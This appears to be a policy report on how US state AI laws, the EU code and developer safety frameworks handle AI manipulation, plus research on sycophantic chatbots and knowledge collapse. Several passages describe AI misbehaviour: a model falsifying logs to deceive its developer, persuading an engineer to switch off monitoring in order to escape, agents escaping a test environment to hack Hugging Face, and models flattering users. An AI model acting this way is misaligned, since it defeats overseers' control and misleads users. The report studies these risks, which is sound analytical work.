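The campaign most clearly fails the requirement of a listed cause. It involves no weapon. The consultant directs the model, so the model isn't acting without human oversight, and it hasn't evaded anyone's control because it is doing what its user asked. Even if the model had thought of the campaign and run it alone, there would be no listed cause, because lying to voters is not a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. If the model had evaded its developer's control to run the campaign, there would be a listed cause, but still no casualties or lost property.

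The cause requirement can also exclude manipulation that kills people. Suppose a wildfire is approaching a town, and a propagandist who wants to discredit the state government uses a model to persuade residents that the evacuation order is a hoax. Eighty people stay and die. The model contributed to more than 50 deaths in a single incident, but a person directed it throughout, and it neither helped with a weapon nor escaped control. SB 53 therefore doesn't require the developer to assess this danger.

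### Fraud and deception of the developer

SB 53 does cover a few kinds of manipulation. The most direct is in its list of crimes, where theft includes "theft by false pretense", or getting someone's property by lying to them. If a model set up a fake investment fund on its own initiative and persuaded people to send it their savings, it would be manipulating them in the ordinary sense, and the list would cover its conduct.

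A fraud would have to cause $1 billion in losses to meet the definition. A fake fund that took $5,000 from each of 100,000 people would cause $500 million, half that amount. With 250,000 victims the losses would reach $1.25 billion, but the developer could still dispute whether 250,000 separate sales made up a single incident. The model must also act with no meaningful human oversight, so the same fraud would fall outside the definition if a criminal gang supervised the model. This is strange, since people run most frauds today and a persuasive model would make their work easier.

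The definition also doesn't cover every large financial loss from a false belief. Suppose a model spreads a rumour that a bank is about to fail, and the bank's shares lose $3 billion in value in an afternoon. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025), legislators exempted risks that would result in a loss of equity value. The exemption excludes losses like this one, which are among the few cases in which manipulation could plausibly do more than $1 billion in damage within a day.

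The other exception concerns a model that deceives its own developer. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. For example, a model might falsify its activity logs to hide that it had copied confidential files. The developer must report this only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The duty does not cover a model deceiving its users, however often it does so.

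A model could also manipulate someone as a step towards a listed harm, for instance by persuading an engineer to switch off a monitoring system so that the model could escape. SB 53 would require the developer to consider that route if it could lead to enough deaths or damage. Even the narrow list therefore gives developers some reason to study how well their models persuade people, but they would study whether a model could persuade a few employees rather than an electorate.

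### What lawmakers said and what commentators infer

Lawmakers explained why they wanted to prevent catastrophes, but said much less about why they limited the laws to them. In the findings at the start of SB 53, the legislature cites concerns about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It calls for targeted rules that balance the technology's benefits against its material risks and avoid burdening smaller companies, though it accepts that smaller developers' models may eventually need further legislation. The findings do not mention manipulation, so they do not explain why the law leaves it out.

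Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor of Illinois's SB 315, said the bill puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats. The Daily Herald reported that the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, to which governments had responded with safeguards rather than bans. These are reasons for regulating dangerous technology, and they would also apply to manipulation if it were dangerous enough.

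California's legislative record contains a more specific explanation of why SB 53 is modest. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected to a solution not informed by empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. The California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis quotes his veto message and describes how he then convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), drew on empirical research, historical analysis and simulations. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presents SB 53 as applying the group's "trust, but verify" approach.

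By September 2025, legislators had narrowed some of the bill's definitions, added exemptions and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. They made these changes to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly's September analysis. One threshold, however, became easier to meet. In July the bill's definition required more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the Assembly's analysis at the time, but the final version lowered the casualty figure to 50 people killed or seriously injured.

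Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. This fits the Assembly's account, because technology companies were among the opponents, but the record of amendments cannot show that lobbying kept manipulation off the list. SB 1047 hadn't named manipulation either. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more sympathetic, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That argument concerns what developers should have to do, rather than which harms the law should cover. A legislature could require transparency about manipulation as easily as about weapons.

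### The case for a short list

The best argument for the narrow list therefore has to draw on the laws' design as much as on what their sponsors said. The state laws require deaths, injuries or property losses, so regulators and courts don't have to decide which beliefs are distorted. If a model helps someone release a nerve agent in a railway station, coroners can count the dead, and nobody will defend the attack as a legitimate use of AI. But when a model persuades a voter to stay at home on election day, nobody can easily establish whether she would otherwise have voted, and some people may even think the campaign told her something true.

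This clarity matters more under SB 53 than it would under a voluntary code, because violations carry civil penalties. The Act prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If manipulation were a catastrophic risk, a company that called its chatbot unlikely to manipulate voters could be sued over the meaning of "manipulate". Companies might respond by publishing as little as possible, which would defeat the purpose of a transparency law. The Act reduces this danger by protecting statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

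The choice of regulator also supports limiting the list to catastrophic harm. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois gives the equivalent role to its emergency management and homeland security agency. These offices deal with fires, attacks and epidemics. They have no obvious expertise in judging whether a chatbot's account of a candidate's water policy is misleading, and many voters would not trust a state agency to make that judgement during an election. Having an agency make it could also raise free-speech objections that don't arise with nerve agents. OpenAI has given related reasons for leaving persuasion out of its own framework.

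Supporters can also point to the votes. SB 53 passed an Assembly committee 10 to 0 in September 2025. SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies its sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. Republicans and Democrats who disagree about whether falsehoods or censorship online is the greater danger can agree that models should not help people build weapons. Adding manipulation to the list would reopen that disagreement and might keep the rest of the law from passing. CSIS observes that the heaviest regulatory approaches have failed in the states while more moderate ones have become law.

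SB 1047 makes this political argument less certain, because that bill also concentrated on mass casualties and severe damage, and Newsom vetoed it. The biggest change between the two bills was in developers' duties, as SB 53 replaced a duty to prevent harm with a duty to publish and report. These lighter duties may explain the later agreement better than the short list does. The point is untested, because no state has voted on a bill like SB 53 that also covers manipulation.

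The argument from countable harm also has limits, because numerical thresholds define a catastrophe without making one easier to predict. Harm can be counted after a disaster, but SB 53 requires developers to assess risks beforehand. A developer must judge how likely its model is to contribute to more than 50 deaths, and experts disagree widely about such estimates for biological weapons.

A demand for severe and countable harm justifies the casualty and damage figures, but not the list of causes. A legislature could keep the figures and add manipulation as a fourth cause. The wildfire hoax would then count, and so would the supervised fraud that took $1.25 billion if a court treated it as a single incident. The election campaign would still be excluded, along with ordinary advertising and political argument. Regulators would face few disputed cases, because they would have to decide whether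 a model had manipulated people only if they had first found a risk of many deaths or huge losses. Supporters of the present list could reasonably answer that such cases are too rare to justify another set of tests, but that depends on evidence about what persuasive models can do.

The state laws are unlikely to supply that evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, describes how governments that act too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by making developers disclose evidence that can inform later policy. This works for the listed risks. But developers have no duty to disclose anything about manipulation, so a legislature waiting for better evidence before acting on manipulation will not get it from this law.

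A hacking incident in 2026 showed that a narrow definition can also miss harm from a listed cause. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, and Wiener thought Newsom should have accepted the original, broader bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law gave a quick and definite answer, as supporters of clear thresholds would hope, but hardly anyone was satisfied with it.

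### Chatbot, deepfake and fraud laws

Defenders of the short list also reply that states deal with manipulation in other laws. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) claims that California has laws on nearly every major area of AI policy, including companion chatbots, deepfakes and fraud. An earlier statement by the Governor of California (2026) lists protections against self-harm, sexually explicit deepfakes and scams that use AI-generated robocalls. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes a similar division across the country, with some state bills aimed at frontier models and others at particular uses such as companion chatbots and mental health treatment.

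This division makes sense because manipulation takes many forms, and a rule for one of them can be much more precise than a general definition. A legislature can require a companion chatbot to respond to signs of suicidal thinking, or ban a fake recording of a candidate's voice, without defining manipulation. These laws also apply to the people and companies that cause the harm.

Among state laws, California's bot law, passed in 2018, comes closest to covering the election campaign. It prohibits using a bot to deceive someone online about its artificial identity and the content of its messages in order to influence a vote. If the model posed as a neighbour when it lied to the nurse about her hospital, the consultant would be breaking this law. But someone who discloses that they are using a bot is not liable, so the consultant could introduce the model as an AI assistant and have it tell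 her the same lie.

Election-deepfake laws would probably not apply, because they generally concern realistic fake images, audio or video, and the campaign consists of written conversations. Companion-chatbot laws protect people, especially children, who form attachments to a chatbot or tell it about thoughts of self-harm. They were not written for an adult who asks a general-purpose assistant about a candidate. Fraud laws protect the nurse from losing money, so they do not cover manipulation of her vote.

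States could fill some of these gaps by redrafting their laws, for example by extending a bot law to disclosed bots, subject to the limits on regulating political speech. But like the EU's Article 5 ban, all these laws apply once someone uses a model or offers it to the public, so none of them requires a developer to find out before release how well a new model manipulates people. If a new model were five times as effective as the last one at keeping voters at home, the developer might not know, and the state would learn of it only if investigators traced a campaign afterwards. The state might never find a campaign run from abroad, let alone punish the people running it.

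The EU already had laws on particular uses when it put manipulation in the code, so such laws can exist alongside a duty to assess models. Defenders of the US approach could reasonably call this duplication if the laws on particular uses caught most of the harm. Too little is known about undetected campaigns to say yet what share those laws catch.

### California's November 2026 recommendations

California has begun to reconsider its frontier law, for reasons largely unrelated to manipulation. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, cites apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products and agents that defeated companies' security protocols. A panel of four experts then advised on recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November.

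The proposals would give the state much more power over developers. California would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, and independent auditors would test models throughout training and use. Officials could order the shutdown of a dangerous system in an emergency. They could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists the proposals, which would also require companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

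Neither the governor's announcement nor that account proposes adding manipulation to the list of catastrophic risks. Recursive self-improvement is the danger that receives new attention. The state would decide what the baseline standards required, so they could cover manipulation, but nothing in the announcement suggests that they will. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December 2026.

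SB 53's built-in review is unlikely to widen the list either. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine which companies the law covers. The review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk, so the department does not have to consider whether those companies should test for manipulation.

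## How AI developers' safety frameworks treat persuasion

The US state laws let developers decide whether to test their models for manipulation, and in 2025 two of the largest made opposite choices. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and how it responds when it finds them. In September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. OpenAI and Google have both signed the EU code, so they have to assess manipulation in Europe whatever their own frameworks cover.

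### OpenAI's persuasion scale

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its framework (OpenAI, 2023), which tracked four areas: persuasion, hacking, a model's ability to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI graded models low, medium, high or critical in each area. A model rated medium for persuasion was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece. A high one would match a "country-wide change agent", meaning someone able to shift opinion across a nation. A critical one could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

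OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place, and it would stop developing any model that still scored critical despite them. But the scale covered every kind of persuasion, so a model that convinced people with accurate evidence would have scored as high as one that did it by lying.

OpenAI reported the grades in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. For GPT-4o in 2024, it measured how much AI-written articles and chatbot conversations changed people's views on political topics. The AI material was no more persuasive than human material overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI graded the model's text as barely medium risk and its voice as low risk.

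To test persuasion in o1 and other later models, OpenAI used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Graders rated how persuasive replies from the models and from forum members were. A model's reply had roughly an 80% to 90% chance of being rated more persuasive than a human's, but OpenAI kept the risk grade for persuasion at medium because it saw no clearly superhuman performance. In another test, a model played a con artist and tried to talk a second model into handing over money.

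None of these tests closely resembles an election or a real fraud. People who post on ChangeMyView have asked for counterarguments, a grader can rate a reply highly without changing their mind, and a chatbot is a questionable substitute for a fraud victim.

OpenAI's recent models had already risen to medium risk for persuasion by the time the company dropped the tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). If a model had scored one grade higher, OpenAI could not have released it until safeguards brought the score down. The timing was convenient for the company, but that does not establish why it made the change.

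### OpenAI's reasons for removing persuasion

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, the company tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable route from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the ability closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the economic damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
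- **Net new:** nobody could do the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

OpenAI judges that biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement meet the criteria, but persuasion does not. In the framework, it doesn't assess persuasion against each criterion separately. Its explanation refers readers to the definition of severe harm, so persuasion probably falls short mainly on severity.

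That definition requires far more harm than California's does. A hoax that kept 80 people in the path of a wildfire would exceed SB 53's casualty figure but fall far short of OpenAI's. A hidden campaign that changed an election result would also fall outside OpenAI's definition, unless someone could trace hundreds of billions of dollars in damage to it.

OpenAI also argues that many of the problems need solutions at a "systemic or societal level". It mentions its work with C2PA, a group that sets standards for labelling where images and other media come from, and its support for state legislation on such labels in Florida and California. Labels can help people recognise a fake photograph, but they would do little for a voter in a long conversation with a chatbot, who may already know that a machine is writing.

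In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would move persuasion risks from the framework to other policies. One is the Model Spec, a public document on how OpenAI's models should behave, which prohibits using them to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for influence operations among its users. The company says it continues to study how persuasive its models are and how they affect people's emotional well-being. These measures may well stop some campaigns, but none sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must add protections or hold a model back.

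OpenAI could have made persuasion a Research Category instead of dropping it entirely. The 2025 framework introduced Research Categories for abilities that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons there because it cannot fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information. Moving persuasion there too would have required OpenAI to keep working on threat models and better tests. Persuasion became the only one of the four original areas with neither a Tracked Category nor a Research Category.

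OpenAI's framework still partly covers persuasion under other categories. Its research category on long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks", such as tricking an employee into revealing a password, and another category covers models that deceive the people or systems overseeing them. In these categories, OpenAI considers manipulation only as a step towards some other harm, as SB 53 does.

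### The argument over the removal

Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which makes tools against AI-manipulated content, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation through terms of service, and added that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

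Persuasion is hard to measure, but OpenAI had published persuasion grades for months, so it could evidently measure something. Its own criterion requires a test that tracks the potential for severe harm, and a score from a debating forum doesn't obviously do that. This is a better reason to improve the tests than to drop persuasion, especially when the framework had just added a category for abilities that nobody can yet measure rigorously.

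In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society. But he objects to OpenAI handing responsibility to others at the top level of its 2023 scale, where a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. He argues that society could not cope with such a model even if people knew in advance and tried to prepare. He also thinks OpenAI should keep responsibility at the high level, but is content for society and other teams at the company to deal with medium-level persuasion. Mowshowitz writes that the purpose of a preparedness framework is to track risks "long before they become problems".

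He seems right about the extreme case. Someone with a critical model could direct bankers, officials or soldiers, and the harm would plainly be severe enough to meet OpenAI's definition. OpenAI tracked three areas in its 2025 framework even though it had no model at the critical level in any area, so it can't exclude persuasion on the grounds that no such model exists yet. Its best reply would be that there is no plausible route to such a model, because people resist persuasion that would hurt them and more capable models might gain little extra power over them. OpenAI does not make that argument in the framework, and whether the argument holds depends on evidence about how far models can change minds.

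### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its critical capability level for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025 and described it as a practical use of its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, keeps the threshold but labels it "exploratory". Google warns that it may change the threshold substantially because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

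A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts as people interact with it. It must also be reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means beyond the harm expected in a world without generative AI, so harm that a rival's chatbot could already cause still counts.

Much depends on how Google interprets these words. "Systematically" seems to exclude a model that succeeds occasionally by luck. Elections would presumably be a high-stakes context, but Google has to identify the contexts itself. "Substantially" is harder to interpret, because the threshold includes no figure and doesn't specify whether a substantial change means a large effect on each person or a large total. If a model talks to two million voters and 60,000 of them stay at home as a result, it has changed the behaviour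 of 3%. That could look like a small effect in an experiment, yet it would decide a close race.

The threshold covers only misuse by people. If a model manipulated its users unprompted, Google would have to rely on the framework's misalignment provisions (misalignment means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), which focus on models that could undermine human control. The EU code is broader here because it counts a model's own tendency to manipulate as a source of risk.

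Google runs early-warning tests before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It also sets an alert threshold to give notice before a model reaches the critical level. If a model reaches that level, Google must develop safeguards, which may include further safety training, monitoring and identity checks on users. It must also write a safety case, and the responsible governance body has to accept the remaining risk before external release. Version 3.1 of its framework introduced a lower set of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These apply to weapons and misalignment but not yet to manipulation, so a moderately manipulative model triggers no extra steps.

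Google may also conclude that releasing a model adds little risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. The safeguards Google requires against manipulation could therefore depend partly on companies that have no manipulation threshold.

The framework also recommends a level of security for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can strip out the safeguards. For manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+". This is the second level of a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, to which Google adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than governments. Examples include background checks, dedicated teams for insider threats and round-the-clock incident response. Google recommends the same level for weapons and hacking, and Levels 3 and 4 for models that greatly accelerate or automate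 AI research.

Google gives two reasons for not setting stricter security measures for manipulation: the harm would develop more slowly, and society has workable defences against large-scale misuse. It therefore doesn't think the risk justifies measures that would substantially hold back innovation. The framework doesn't elaborate, but slower harm presumably leaves more time to respond. A nerve agent can kill within minutes, whereas journalists might expose an influence campaign while it is still running.

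This reasoning works only if somebody notices the campaign, and outsiders can see little of private conversations with a chatbot. A developer also cannot take back stolen weights once it discovers the harm. Governments are likely thieves because they run influence campaigns and have the means to steal a model, but Google describes Level 2+ mainly as protection against insiders and non-state groups. Google acknowledges in its note on hacking that well-resourced states might want the model, but does not mention them in its note on manipulation.

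OpenAI and Google both rely on society to deal with much of the problem. For this reason, OpenAI handles persuasion outside its main framework, and Google requires only moderate security once a model reaches the threshold. Google's choice is easier to defend while the evidence is thin, because Google keeps testing and may discover that society's defences are weaker than it thought.

### Other developers' frameworks

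Most large developers' published frameworks have treated manipulation more like OpenAI's than like Google's. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Meta and xAI, among others, with the EU code. None of those three companies' 2025 frameworks had a capability threshold for manipulation, and neither did Microsoft's February 2025 framework. The similarity between OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks is partly deliberate, since OpenAI drew on Meta's when setting its own five criteria.

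| Developer | Version | Main risks covered | Manipulation threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | No |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | Weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Yes, exploratory |
| Anthropic | May 2025 | Weapons; automation of AI research | No |
| Meta | July 2025 | Hacking; chemical and biological weapons | No |
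| Microsoft | February 2025 | Weapons; hacking; advanced autonomy | No |
| xAI | August 2025 | Weapons and hacking; loss of control | No |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | 2025 | Seven areas, including hacking, weapons, persuasion and deception | Yes |

Companies often revise their safety frameworks, so the 2025 lists may be out of date. Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI accepted the EU code's safety chapter, so they must set tiers for manipulation even if their main frameworks don't cover it.

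Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, include persuasion and manipulation among the risks in their joint framework. The framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones for each risk. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development or release until it has reduced the risk enough.

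Researchers who applied the scheme to recent models in 2025 put most of them in the yellow zone for persuasion, because the models were already effective at influencing people. No model reached yellow for hacking, and none reached red for anything. Persuasion may be worth tracking because it was one of the areas where models had come closest to the red zone. But a warning that applies to most models does little to help a developer decide which ones need extra safeguards.

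### How OpenAI responds to the EU code

A company can sign the EU code and still leave persuasion out of its main framework by writing a second document for regulators. OpenAI published such a document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It serves as both the framework that California requires under SB 53 and a public summary of the one that the EU code requires. OpenAI (2026) explained in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new document applies the relevant parts of that framework to specific legal duties.

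OpenAI's new document again includes harmful manipulation, as one of four systemic risks. It defines this as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. The definition closely follows the EU's wording, but the EU also names the distortion of beliefs. OpenAI's closest equivalent is its mention of campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

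The code also requires signatories to define tiers of manipulative ability, but OpenAI's document defines none. Its chapter on risk tiers describes three tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier could do. The chapter has only one paragraph on manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and notes that "this risk tier" may change substantially, though it never describes one. It estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but is still in the early stages of developing an approach for manipulation.

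Immature science can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and still published all three. A likelier explanation is that it had no threshold to copy. Some of the hacking and weapons tiers repeat the Preparedness Framework almost word for word, which has had nothing on persuasion since April 2025. The 2023 scale was an obvious starting point, but OpenAI would have had to adapt it to distinguish manipulation from honest argument.

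On the public evidence, OpenAI meets the duty to identify manipulation as a systemic risk but has not shown that it meets the duty to set tiers. This does not prove a breach, because the published document is a summary and a fuller version for the AI Office could include tiers that the public cannot see. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (July 2026) describes the two frameworks as working together to guide decisions about risk and safeguards. It covers hacking in detail but does not discuss manipulation.

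OpenAI says that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. This position has some merit, because investigators can see what real users attempt and how many people they reach, whereas testers before release have to guess. The code also allows developers to use information from monitoring. But if the full version has no tiers either, OpenAI would be asking the AI Office to accept monitoring in place of the tiers the code requires. Unlike a tier set in advance, monitoring begins when the public is already using the model, and it can't cover copies that people run on their own computers.

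In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its main framework, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement followed the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's conclusion that its upcoming Astra model might have reached a critical threshold for hacking. Neither gives much reason to expect the new version to cover persuasion again.

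## The case that risk lists miss gradual harm to public knowledge

The EU code and the US state laws treat manipulation differently, but both focus on dangerous acts by a person or a model. Some researchers think the most serious damage to public knowledge could come from ordinary use of chatbots, with no attacker and no single disaster. Suppose 100 million people a day ask chatbots about their work, their health and their quarrels, and the answers lean slightly towards what each person already believes. After ten years, people might be worse at noticing their own mistakes and agreeing on facts, even though hardly any of the conversations would have alarmed an evaluator.

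The existing lists capture gradual harm to public knowledge poorly. SB 53 requires a single incident, which this harm is not. It also doesn't fit the EU code's entry on manipulation, because nobody planned it, though a developer could still choose to treat it as a further systemic risk under the code's looser criteria. OpenAI's framework requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, so slow damage would qualify only if it was irremediable.

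### Sycophantic advice

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, it gets only one side of the story and often supports it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

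The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, and others to a franker one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts. In one of those, it made no significant difference whether participants thought the advice came from an AI or a person. The study measured intentions, so it doesn't show whether people went on to apologise less often.

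Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to fix the problem.

Factual reasoning can suffer too. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to guess the hidden rule behind number sequences. An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one told to supply only examples that fitted the user's guess, and users became more confident. With random examples, they would have seen numbers that obeyed the rule but contradicted their guess.

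Experiments can't show how often chatbots distort beliefs in daily life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, the four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, had a model rate whether each conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values.

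About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce about 76,000. Claude seldom invented falsehoods in these conversations. More often it agreed with what the user already thought, for example that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against them. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users ended relationships or lost money. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% for software development.

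These figures are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could easily have confused moderate cases with severe ones. Moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate sample of conversations that users had rated. The researchers could not explain the rise. More vulnerable people may have started using Claude or leaving ratings.

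The best evidence on the other side is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

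In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ordinary chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but it still moved people away from their leanings. It brought the choices of opposing groups closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. The more sycophantic version had a weaker effect, but it didn't leave people further apart than when they decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to polarise people.

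The two sets of experiments are compatible, because a flattering adviser can be better than none and still worse than an honest one. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a franker one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's control group had no chatbot. The topics also differed. A chatbot can give an investor new information about shares, but in a family quarrel it has only the user's account. Sycophancy therefore probably does more damage in personal disputes than in decisions where the chatbot has useful facts to add.

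Conlon and Schwardmann also give some reason to doubt that competition will make chatbots ever more flattering. Their participants found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which suggests that commercial models may already flatter users about as much as users like. They tested 54 other models and found no steady increase in sycophancy over time.

### Reliance on a few models

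Accurate AI advice could also damage public knowledge. A saver choosing an investment needs general knowledge, such as how shares differ from government bonds, and personal knowledge, such as how much risk she can bear. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) uses a similar example to explain that people usually learn both together. The saver learns things about bonds while studying her own options, and she can pass them on to others.

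*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this mathematically. When people make an effort to learn, they benefit themselves and add a little to the community's stock of general knowledge. If an AI agent gives the saver a good recommendation, she has less reason to study, so she adds less. If recommendations are accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort in response, the economy can tip into a state where general knowledge eventually disappears. More accurate AI makes people better off up to a point, beyond which they can end up worse off.

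*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises the model for assuming that AI cannot produce general knowledge itself. This is a serious objection, because an AI system that discovers something and publishes it adds to general knowledge. The model's result also depends heavily on how much people reduce their effort when AI helps them, which nobody has measured. The paper cites one piece of evidence for the model, a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. The fall fits the theory, but it doesn't show that programmers know less. They may have moved their questions to chatbots and still be learning from the answers.

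Relying on one source creates a different problem. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model AI systems that combine information from many people and give it back to them. In the model, systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improve learning, but if a single global system replaces them, people learn less about at least one subject. For example, farmers in one valley might lose what a local adviser knew about their soil, because a general chatbot gives them the same answer as everyone else. This result is also theoretical, so it does not estimate the size of the harm.

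### Convergence of ideas and style

If models tend to produce similar answers, people who use them may start to think and write alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, many models' metaphors about time fell into just two groups.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined that example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and did not find two groups. They also objected that the original study had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a soup recipe, whoever writes them. Some similarity remained after a stricter comparison, but the researchers could increase variety simply by changing the prompt, and they left open whether the hivemind is real.

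Even similar outputs would not prove that people's opinions are converging. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), an overview of longer-term harms, cites growing evidence that AI draws people towards common ideas and forms of expression. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which they present as reassuring, may be further evidence, because their chatbot made people's choices more alike. Convergence is welcome when a question has a right answer, but there is no right answer to how much of your money to give away. A society could become less polarised but lose some of the disagreement that helps it find mistakes.

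### Distrust of genuine evidence

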